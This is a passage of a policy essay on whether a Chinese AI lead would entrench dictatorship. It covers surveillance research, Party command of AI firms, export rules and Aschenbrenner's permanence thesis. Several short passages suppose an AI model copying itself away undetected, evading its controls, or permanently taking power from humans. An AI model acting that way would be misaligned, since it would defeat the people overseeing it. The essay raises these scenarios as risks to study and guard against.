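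A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter, and a larger stock of AI and cameras together reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference either, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect richer or better-run cities buying more technology.

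The estimate is uncertain. In the basic version of the analysis, the main result meets only a loose threshold for statistical significance, though it meets a stricter one when the researchers account for population. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so cities that bought more may have differed in ways nobody measured. News reports also miss some protests, and the study can't show whether people stayed home because the police had identified them or because they feared being identified. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

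The other half of the study covers companies whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest. Two years later, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. Around five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. A likely reason is that police work gives a company money and access to vast amounts of data, which it can use to improve other products. The researchers found no sign that competitors without contracts suffered.

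This makes it harder to argue that repression will hold back Chinese AI. But the study counts new and upgraded products, most of them modest inventions, and covers only facial recognition. A company that trains language models may gain much less from surveillance footage.

### Selling surveillance abroad

Some of the same companies also sell abroad, though less often than the political debate might suggest. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals among the 7,837 firms. Firms that won security contracts after unrest were three to four percentage points more likely to begin exporting than firms that won other government contracts at such times. That is a large relative difference because very few of these firms export.

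The records they used include Huawei's 2015 sale of a "safe city" system to Laos, a one-party state. The researchers also mention reports of sales to many other autocracies, but describe this evidence as anecdotal. A sales record doesn't show whether the police got the system working, or whether they arrested more dissidents afterwards.

Anthropic makes the stronger claim that Chinese exports have helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent and have entrenched authoritarian rule. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this sort of reasoning in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He quotes Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, two scholars of internet governance, who see the same "soft-technological determinism" in the fear of Chinese exports as in the old American "Internet Freedom" agenda. Technological determinism is the belief that a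 technology pushes every society toward the same politics. American officials once expected the internet to bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran, but it didn't. Yoo and Mueller think Chinese internet technology is just as unlikely to make other countries authoritarian.

Yoo and Mueller's comparison is a good argument against the idea that a democracy will become a dictatorship because it bought Chinese equipment, but a weaker one against the claim that exports help dictators who are already in power. A Chinese system might make life harder for dissidents in Laos, for example, even if it would not change Brazil's politics. Yoo and Mueller were writing about internet infrastructure, which protesters can use as well as the police, whereas a facial-recognition system mostly helps whoever runs the cameras. They also limit their conclusion to governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism.

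The Chinese results make that second effect believable but don't prove it. A Chinese police department has a national identity database, plenty of cameras and no independent court to restrain it. A poorer government that buys the software but lacks these conditions may gain little from it. Researchers could repeat the weather study in the importing countries if they knew when each police force began using its system.

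Companies in democracies are part of this trade too. According to Human Rights Watch, the American company Thermo Fisher Scientific supplied Xinjiang's police with some of their DNA sequencers and announced only in February 2019 that it would stop. The trade records that Beraja and colleagues used include a German company's security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and Israeli technology that Brazil's federal police used against drug smugglers. Russia makes its own facial recognition and already uses it for political control. Autocrats can therefore get these tools outside China, and an American lead in frontier models would not take them away.

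### What the record says about more capable AI

The Chinese government says its surveillance in Xinjiang is meant to stop terrorism, and the region has suffered real attacks, including a market bombing in Urumqi in 2014. But the platform also recorded whether people avoided using their front doors, which officials mainly looking for bombers would have little reason to track. Human Rights Watch concluded that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the platform. Party officials used it to find people they considered unreliable. In the week for which figures leaked, they interned most of the people it flagged. It is reasonable to expect the same leadership to use a much more capable system for similar purposes if it could.

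The Party's success in commanding the platform is little evidence that it could make a superintelligence obey, because there was no risk that the platform would pursue aims of its own. The protest study can't settle the permanence premise either, since a government that makes unrest less likely on days when the weather favors it could still be removed.

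## Whether the gains would go to a state monopoly: Chinese AI companies and the Party

In his July 2024 op-ed, Sam Altman warned that authoritarian governments would keep tight control of AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits to strengthen their own power. Applied to China, this is a version of the control premise, and it conflates three kinds of monopoly. A monopoly of ownership would mean that the state owned the AI companies and collected their profits. A monopoly of command would let the state tell the companies what to build, whom to serve and when to stop, regardless of who owned them. A monopoly of benefit would mean that the state withheld the useful results, such as new medicines or cheap software, from everyone else.

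The state does not own all of China's AI companies. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, High-Flyer. The claim that the gains would go to a state monopoly therefore depends on whether the state commands these companies and benefits from their gains.

### Intelligence, data and software flaws

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. An intelligence officer could cite it when asking Moonshot for a user's conversations, and the company could not appeal to an independent court. Such requests are secret, so outsiders don't know how many AI companies have received one or whether any has refused.

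The more specific Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for a criminal investigation or for national security. Companies also may not hand data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. Officials enforce the data laws. In July 2022 the internet regulator cited the Data Security Law, among others, when it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan. Legislators have since added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but it created no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a briefing from the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI.

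Another 2021 regulation may matter more for frontier models. A company that makes network products must report a security flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without help, the Party would have had first access to it. In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding grants that this claim has "some validity" but quotes a study that found the regulation unclear about who counts as a provider of network products, how closely a researcher must be tied to one before the duty applies, and how serious a flaw has to be. It also cast doubt on whether the ministry could cope with the number of reports, and found that Chinese researchers were still contributing to vulnerability disclosures.

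One case suggests that officials read the duty broadly. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. Alibaba hadn't made Log4j, so it was not obviously the "provider." Even under a broad reading, companies would have to report the flaws but not hand over the model that found them, though a steady supply of unrepaired flaws might be enough for an intelligence agency.

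### The Party inside private companies

Under the Party's constitution, any workplace with at least three Party members should have a Party organization, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In state-owned companies, the organization considers major decisions before the board does. In private companies it has no formal right to do so, and its visible work is often study sessions and volunteering. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much it influences a laboratory's research.

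A state shareholding can be tiny and still carry a vote on the board. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. A stake like that brings the government almost none of the profit. The duty to register algorithms covers recommendation systems as well as chatbots. The internet regulator published its first 30 entries in August 2022, with short descriptions of what each algorithm did. Officials learn from registration which algorithms exist and get an occasion to object, but this gives them much less control than running the systems would.

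The campaign against technology companies in 2020 and 2021 is the clearest case of the state commanding companies it did not own. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they had halted what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of his payments company, Ant Group. The following April the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for making merchants sell only on its platforms. Both actions had ordinary regulatory reasons, since Ant lent heavily while carrying little of the risk, and other countries also punish dominant platforms. But founders all over China saw how quickly officials could act.

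Companies also have reasons to please officials without being told to. According to an argument published in Lawfare, Chinese AI firms follow the government's priorities because they depend on it for resources, and tighter American export controls deepen that dependence. The political scientist Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at UC San Diego, describes how this works in Patel's 2025 podcast interview, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. When a robotics or chip company applies to a state bank for a loan, the bank can ask an expert group at the industry ministry whether the technology is real. If the sector is strategic, the bank doesn't much care whether the company ever makes money.

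Anthropic adds that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI and has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is evidence of how the military uses AI, but not of who commands DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the Chinese military, like any other, could have downloaded them without asking the company.

### Engineers who can't travel and a company that couldn't leave

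In 2026 officials began to treat AI researchers somewhat like nuclear scientists. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval to travel abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank. Previously, some engineers only had to report their travel plans. By late September the rule also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to InternetUA's *Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям зі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays a later Bloomberg report.

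Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion in December 2025. On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Two of the founders had been unable to leave China since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order was one sentence long, gave no explanation and referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a legal entity. The firm interprets the order to mean that a company can't escape Chinese review by moving its headquarters if its founders, research or core technology still have ties to the mainland.

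These powers support the command part of the control premise fairly well, since officials can stop a sale, keep an engineer in the country and punish a founder. But stopping a company from doing something is easier than directing it, and there are signs that laboratories do as they like until somebody notices. InternetUA also reports that in September 2026 the internet regulator was looking into suspicions that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. If that is true, two of China's best-known laboratories were sending their customers' questions to an American competitor, which a ministry in close command of them would be unlikely to order.

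### Who gets the use of Chinese models

For several years Chinese companies have published their best work, which a state that wanted to keep AI's benefits to itself would not allow. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes a diverse group of Chinese open-weight developers whose models are widely adopted abroad. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai compete for the same users. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with more than 2 trillion parameters.

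The companies have their own reasons to release their models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* suggests that an open release attracts investors, talent and perhaps cloud customers, and lets a company short of chips reach users it couldn't serve from its own computers. Beijing gains goodwill and a cheap competitor to expensive American models. The developer gives up revenue, since anyone can run the model without paying for it.

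Users abroad already receive a large part of the benefit, and Beijing can't recall a model they have downloaded. But the benefit is spread unevenly. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up more than a terabyte of memory, so a village clinic would have to rent access from a company that owns the hardware, though that company could be outside China, in Frankfurt or São Paulo for example.

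Some laboratories have begun to keep the weights of their models private. Alibaba did so in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, and in May 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary. That claim was at best premature, since Kimi K3 came out two months later and a September briefing listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) is titled "China is open-sourcing its best AI models." A company that closes a model may simply want to charge for it, as American companies do.

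The government's intentions matter more here. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 officials were talking to AI companies about limiting exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published draft rules. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a license to export the weights, source code or design of a model that meets any of three tests: at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on some measure such as performance, safety or amount of use. Four released Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, had passed the parameter threshold, but none was thought to have reached the training threshold. Companies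 had to start registering covered exports immediately, but the rest was still a proposal when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described it in December.

The draft is milder than it sounds. According to the commerce ministry, as reported in etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026), open-source releases would get automatic licenses, models already public would be exempt, and foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet. An outright ban would apply to narrower categories, which Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, says include AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, models trained on the most sensitive national data, and frontier agents used by the military or at the core of government. He asks whether the automatic licenses will be extra paperwork or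 a new way to control open models, which is unclear from the draft.

Supporters of the control premise can point out that the draft licensing rules apply to the most capable models. Officials may worry little about a chatbot that is a few months behind the American ones and much more about a system that could decide a war. Today's open releases are therefore good evidence that the party-state doesn't hoard AI on principle, but weak evidence of what it would do with superintelligence. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to release large models before the rules become final, so for now the draft may speed up releases.

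### Beijing's account and the American comparison

The Chinese government says it wants to share AI. In July 2025 it presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference found the plan's safety proposals detailed but its implementation unclear. A year later 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which is supposed to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and developing countries, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. The consultancy Trivium China (2026) doubts that the organization will catch on, because China has started and then abandoned several such bodies.

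These promises come from an interested party, but they do contradict the idea that the government keeps everything for itself. They are also compatible with a wish for power, because sharing AI can strengthen the government's position too. The commerce ministry has said that members of the new organization will find it easier to get Chinese technology, so access would be partly a reward for joining.

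The American AI industry is also concentrated. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five American companies with updated safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and most of the country's frontier models come from them. Tech Policy Press observes that American companies keep even their older models closed. Chinese companies have therefore been more generous with access to the technology itself. The US government also gives AI companies orders. According to RANE, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026 to block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, months before Beijing published its draft.

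The two countries differ in what a company can do after the government gives it an order. An American company can sue the government, brief reporters and support the president's opponents at the next election. In China, Jack Ma largely disappeared from public view for months after making one critical speech. American AI may make a small group of shareholders enormously rich, which would be another kind of monopoly on the benefits, but those shareholders don't control the courts and the police. Unchecked state command is so far mainly a Chinese problem, although concentrated ownership is a problem in both countries.

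### Would the Party restrain an AI it could not control?

Shih argues that the Party will insist on "brakes" for AI, his term for a way of stopping everything if necessary, because an AI that nobody could control would threaten its power. Its leaders, he says, care more about keeping power than about growth or public health, and will accept a worse outcome rather than let banks or scientists become more independent. He expects the Party to give people in agencies and companies the job of using the brakes. He is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this.

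His best evidence is a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and technology. Ding said, in Shih's paraphrase, that China should invest in AI but can't go all out without knowing what the brakes are. Later statements fit this. The commerce ministry said its draft export rules were partly meant to keep AI under human control, and China's AI regulator raised loss-of-control risks in September 2026, according to Concordia AI's list of briefings. The government has also put other goals ahead of speed, for example when it turned down Nvidia chips that its laboratories could have used.

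Officials have also publicized rulings in favor of workers whom companies replaced with AI. Chinese labor law lets an employer end a contract when circumstances change so much that nobody can carry it out. The courts ruled that an employer's own decision to adopt AI did not count as such a change. If other courts follow, workers will keep some of the gains, and companies will have less reason to buy AI just to cut staff. But publicized cases reflect what officials want courts to do, not how often workers win. The rulings also slow layoffs, which is different from slowing the training of a dangerous model.

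Other evidence goes against Shih. He agrees that the official reaction was "very enthusiastic" when DeepSeek became famous. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a November 2025 report by CAICT, the government research institute, treated loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. And the controls Shih describes were built for censorship. Asked what would make DeepSeek's team pull the plug, he gave the example of AI spreading material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. Censors would recognize that material, but they would have no way to notice that a model had copied itself to another computer if it still answered every political question correctly.

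Detecting such a model requires technical tests, and Chinese laboratories have published few of them. Anthropic says that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic competes with these companies, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* makes a similar criticism. None of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, however, published a plan for managing frontier risks and the results of its own tests. American companies disclose more, but the Future of Life Institute finds that their frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement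 of who decides.

A laboratory that publishes nothing may still test its models and report privately to a ministry, and in a one-party state that might be enough to stop a model. But this works only if the report is honest. Shih himself says that Xi Jinping purges senior officials he believes are stalling, which gives everyone below him a reason to report good news. The early days of Covid-19 are a discouraging precedent. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness, for spreading rumors. An engineer in Hangzhou who saw a model evading its controls would have to tell superiors who had promised Beijing a success. If they ignored the warning and the engineer went to the press, the punishment could be much worse than losing a job.

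If the brakes worked, they would make a runaway AI less likely, which would weaken one reason to fear a Chinese lead. But they would also require officials inside every laboratory who could stop a model or have it changed, and the Party could use those officials to turn the model against its own critics.

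## Aschenbrenner's argument that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the fullest version of the permanence premise on June 4, 2024, in an online essay, *Situational Awareness*. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than humans until the company fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, so he stood to gain if other people came to share his expectations. He thought AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Kannegieter (2024) said this claim rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

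### From faster research to permanent rule

Aschenbrenner begins his chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail," by arguing that once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, a government could run billions of automated researchers day and night, each smarter than any human. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, an army that started with horses and rifles would have modern tanks within a couple of years, nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then stealth aircraft. Robot factories would build billions of drones.

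If a hundred years of progress happen in ten, a country two or three years behind has weapons 20 to 30 years out of date. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks that a lead of one to three years could be decisive, and that a few months might be enough if capability jumps very quickly.

Dictators have always depended on people who might stop obeying. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu, and three days later a firing squad shot him. Robotic soldiers and police that obeyed a single leader would never change sides. Mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection would let him find opponents before they could organize. Aschenbrenner argues that a ruler who no longer faced coups or uprisings could keep power and enforce his version of the truth permanently.

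### What the Gulf War shows

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. He counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) and Malkasian both put the coalition dead at 240. The coalition had guided bombs, better gun sights and early stealth aircraft, which were good but hardly miraculous. Aschenbrenner thinks a technological lead of 20 to 30 years was enough to produce such a one-sided victory.

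Biddle agrees that technology mattered but denies that it explains the result by itself. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and some of the best Iraqi units fought back. The US Marines mostly used 1960s tanks without the army's thermal sights, newer armor or bigger guns, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army did. Biddle argues that the Iraqis made serious mistakes, and that the new weapons made those mistakes far deadlier than older weapons could have. Without the mistakes, he thinks, coalition casualties would probably have matched or exceeded the prewar forecasts, most of which turned out to be more than ten times too high.

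This weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it, because a superintelligence might plan campaigns and train troops in addition to designing weapons, so its owner could have the advantage in skill too. The bad forecasts also show how hard it is to predict what a technological lead is worth. When China's military studied the war, it put much more weight on technology and joint operations than on skill, according to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018). Chinese commanders may therefore find Aschenbrenner's claim convincing whether or not it is true.

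Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could destroy its army without risking an American city. The coalition also stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. The war is good evidence that a technological lead can produce a very one-sided battle, but it provides little evidence about whether the winner could impose its will on a country that can still retaliate with nuclear missiles.

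### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would also overcome nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of about 300 missiles. But if 1% of 300 nuclear missiles got through, they could destroy three cities.

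A country can deter a nuclear attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive one to strike back. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this with Luisa Rodriguez in a November 2025 interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours. An attacker, they said, could try to destroy every weapon at once, disable the systems that leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles fired in return. They expect all of these to remain very difficult:

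- Radar barely works in seawater, so navies have to listen for submarines that engineers have designed to be almost silent.
- Trucks carrying missiles can hide under netting or among decoys.
- Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation even if Britain's government no longer exists.
- Nobody can rehearse the attack on the real targets, because the rehearsal might look like the start of a war.

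Many of these protections are cheap, so the country that is behind doesn't need equally good AI. A missile defense system, by contrast, could cost the United States around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, according to Winter-Levy, and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) is closer to Aschenbrenner's view. It predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, and that the leading country could then build faster than its rival could respond. At a tenth of the price, the missile defense Winter-Levy describes would cost $350 billion, which the United States could afford, but it would still only defend against North Korea.

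The two sides disagree mostly about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect each country to counter the other's moves, as in the Cold War. The US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for a while, but never good enough to risk a disarming attack. Lalwani concedes that a very sudden jump in AI capability, like the one Aschenbrenner expects, could change the outcome. But even if an AI designed a perfect sensor overnight, people or robots would still have to build enormous numbers of these sensors and place them in the sea, including in waters that China defends.

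Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complains of a great deal of hype on this subject, especially from people who work in AI. Aschenbrenner describes weapons that nobody has built and assumes they would all work on the same day against an enemy who was expecting them, though he may turn out to be right. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats as open questions what a decisive advantage would look like and how intelligent an AI would have to be to provide it.

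If nuclear deterrence survives, a Chinese dictator with superintelligence could not simply conquer the United States. But his own nuclear weapons would also protect him from invasion, so only something inside China could end his rule.

### A ruler who needs nobody

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters. The authorities imprisoned him and found other officers, so his refusal did not prevent the massacre. Still, the leaders had to worry about how many others might refuse. A robot army would end that worry if it worked as Aschenbrenner imagines. The system in Xinjiang was far from removing the need for people's cooperation, since it required huge numbers of officials.

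Aschenbrenner is too quick, though, to say that there would be "no more risk of coups." An army that obeyed one man perfectly would threaten the rest of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, as much as it threatened protesters. His colleagues would have a strong reason to divide control of the army while they still could. If they succeeded, the regime might be safe from its citizens, but the people who shared control could still fight each other for power.

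*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines what has ended or changed governments in the past: foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, new technologies that favor new values, and rebellion. It then considers whether these would still matter once AI could do any job as well and as cheaply as a human. An AI does not age, and a ruler could store copies of it in many places. It could learn his views in enough detail to apply them to questions he never faced. If AI systems also did the work of the army and the police, rebels would have to defeat them without help from soldiers or police officers who changed sides.

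Copying errors would not be much of an obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, each copy of a stored instruction has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent. If a computer uses the version most copies agree on, three copies cut the chance of error to about 0.03 percent and five copies to about 0.001 percent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest AI systems could vote in a similar way to correct random changes in their goals. A vote can't correct a flaw that all the copies share, so they also suggest restarting an original version of the AI for important decisions. They admit they can't rule out every source of drift.

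It is less clear how much a ruler would gain by avoiding death. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. China's changes after Mao died in 1976 fit that view. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging. Most dictators apparently lose power in other ways first, so a ruler who never aged would still need the loyal robots.

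Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in could last for millions of years, but only for an institution with no serious rival anywhere, such as a world government. They claim that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it. A dictatorship that ruled only China would still face pressure from abroad. Its officials would also see how people lived elsewhere, and Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because they saw richer and happier societies. Such a dictatorship could last longer than any before it without being permanent.

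### Why Aschenbrenner prefers democracy

Aschenbrenner's fear of dictators rests on more than a belief that American values are better. He writes that he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are," and he trusts error correction, experimentation and competition to improve on what people believe now. Americans banned alcohol in 1920, saw the results and repealed the ban in 1933. If robots had been enforcing a constitution that nobody could amend, the ban would still be in force. By this reasoning, a permanent American order would also be a disaster, because it would preserve mistakes that its founders had not noticed. But Finnveden and colleagues describe a safer kind of lock-in, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting.

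The mechanism would work for anyone who controlled the machines. In the essay's next chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner says that if private companies develop superintelligence, individual chief executives might have the power to "literally coup the US government." They would not need their employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of those employees. He wants a government project instead, under institutions that have restrained American power for centuries. One of his examples of such restraint is generals who refuse illegal orders, but a robot army would make those generals unnecessary.

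*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses how to run a national project, raises the same doubts as Katzke and Futerman and concedes that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this." In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues that laws alone could not control an executive branch with superintelligence, and that legislators and judges should use AI to oversee it.

A case against China in particular therefore needs evidence about China. Aschenbrenner lists the tens of millions of deaths under Mao, the internment of Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, mass surveillance, threats against Taiwan and Xi Jinping's open-ended rule. He also says he does not know the Party's intentions. His list fits the record in Xinjiang. A leadership that turned superintelligence on its opponents at home would meet little resistance, because the army belongs to the Party and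 no independent court or competitive election can remove its leader. An American president who tried the same would at first face opposition from judges, governors and voters. That difference is important, but it doesn't show whether China will develop superintelligence first or try to rule other countries with it.

### Whether the warning creates the threat

Aschenbrenner wants officials to treat AI as a matter of national security. Political scientists call this securitization. Once people accept that something threatens their country's survival, they will tolerate secrecy, emergency spending and even attacks they would otherwise reject.

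The commentator Richard Hanania worried that Aschenbrenner's essay might prompt the Chinese effort it warned of. Hanania thinks Chinese officials often take their ideas from the West. For example, alarm about population growth from groups such as the Club of Rome helped inspire the one-child policy. And when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui created a gene-edited baby, Western ethicists protested and China imprisoned him for three years instead of starting a national program. Hanania expects that if Washington decides AI is mainly a weapon, Beijing will copy the idea. According to Hanania, Aschenbrenner admitted in a podcast interview that this was a difficult trade-off and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read him.

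Aschenbrenner replies that China would notice anyway, because nobody could miss soaring AI revenues and trillion-dollar data centers. The State Council had also called AI a focus of international competition seven years before his essay. Both men were writing about the China of 2024. At the time, Aschenbrenner rated Chinese language models as no better than those of second-tier American laboratories, and expected China to catch up by building faster and stealing algorithms. A year later, *America's Superintelligence Project* called Chinese laboratories "genuine contenders, even absent espionage." By 2026, Chinese officials were limiting their AI researchers' travel. This doesn't settle the argument. The United States had been restricting chip sales to China since 2022, so we can't tell whether Chinese officials were copying American fears, reacting to American policy or following plans of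 their own.

Security language can also be dangerous when both countries are competing. If Chinese leaders believe, even wrongly, that an American superintelligence will soon disable their nuclear weapons, they have a reason to attack the data centers first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to deter one another by threatening such sabotage. Aschenbrenner himself writes that, at least initially, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous."

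His solution is for the United States to build a lead so large that China gives up the race. The United States would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous uses of AI. China would have to trust this promise from a country that, by his account, could destroy China's military without many casualties. The deal would also leave the Party ruling China. Unless the limits covered police robots and surveillance as well as weapons, the Chinese dictatorship could still become permanent at home even if the United States won the race.

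### If the machines do not obey

This argument assumes that somebody has solved the alignment problem. If nobody has, seeking dominance through superintelligence could be a mistake for any country, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns. Aschenbrenner takes the problem seriously and wants an American lead partly to buy time for safety work. Yet he imagines the dictator's robots as "perfectly obedient." These ideas are compatible if, for example, American researchers learn how to control superintelligence and Chinese spies steal the method.

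If nobody learns how, the dictator might lose power to his own AI systems. That might not help anyone else. Finnveden and colleagues think that building ever more capable AI without solving the problem could permanently take power from all humans. Hanania thinks that if the problem can't be solved in time and China is not racing, the United States should perhaps slow down on its own. If China is racing too, he says, governments would have to consider whether they could make a deal with Beijing, because even an American victory might doom everyone.

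## OpenAI's campaign for "democratic AI"

On July 25, 2024, seven weeks after Aschenbrenner published his essay, Sam Altman made a shorter version of the case in a *Washington Post* op-ed. He argued that either the United States and its allies would build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments and movements would use it "to cement and expand their power." He said there was "no third option," according to Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. If authoritarian governments got ahead, he expected them to make companies in America and elsewhere hand over user data, and to develop cyberweapons and new ways of spying on their own citizens.

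Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* gives the four things he wanted:

- Companies and the government should protect model weights and training data from hackers.
- The country should build far more data centers and power plants.
- Washington should explain how it would apply export controls and foreign investment rules, including which chips and data could go into data centers abroad. He called this "commercial diplomacy."
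- Governments should set up an international body for AI, perhaps like the International Atomic Energy Agency or like ICANN, which the US government created in 1998 to coordinate the internet's naming system.

A company that has valuable model weights, needs a lot of electricity and hopes to sell abroad would want the first three even if China had no AI industry. The fourth could restrict OpenAI as well as its rivals. Altman also presented too few possible futures. For example, governments could try to slow AI development by agreement, or the technology could spread so widely that no bloc controlled it. Neither of his two futures includes an authoritarian government allied with the United States, which is the kind of partner OpenAI signed up first.

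### From the op-ed to an export plan

In a submission to the White House on March 13, 2025, OpenAI (2025) contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). It named three democratic principles: a free market, freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools within safety standards, and preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states. None of the three requires voters or legislators to have a say in how AI develops.

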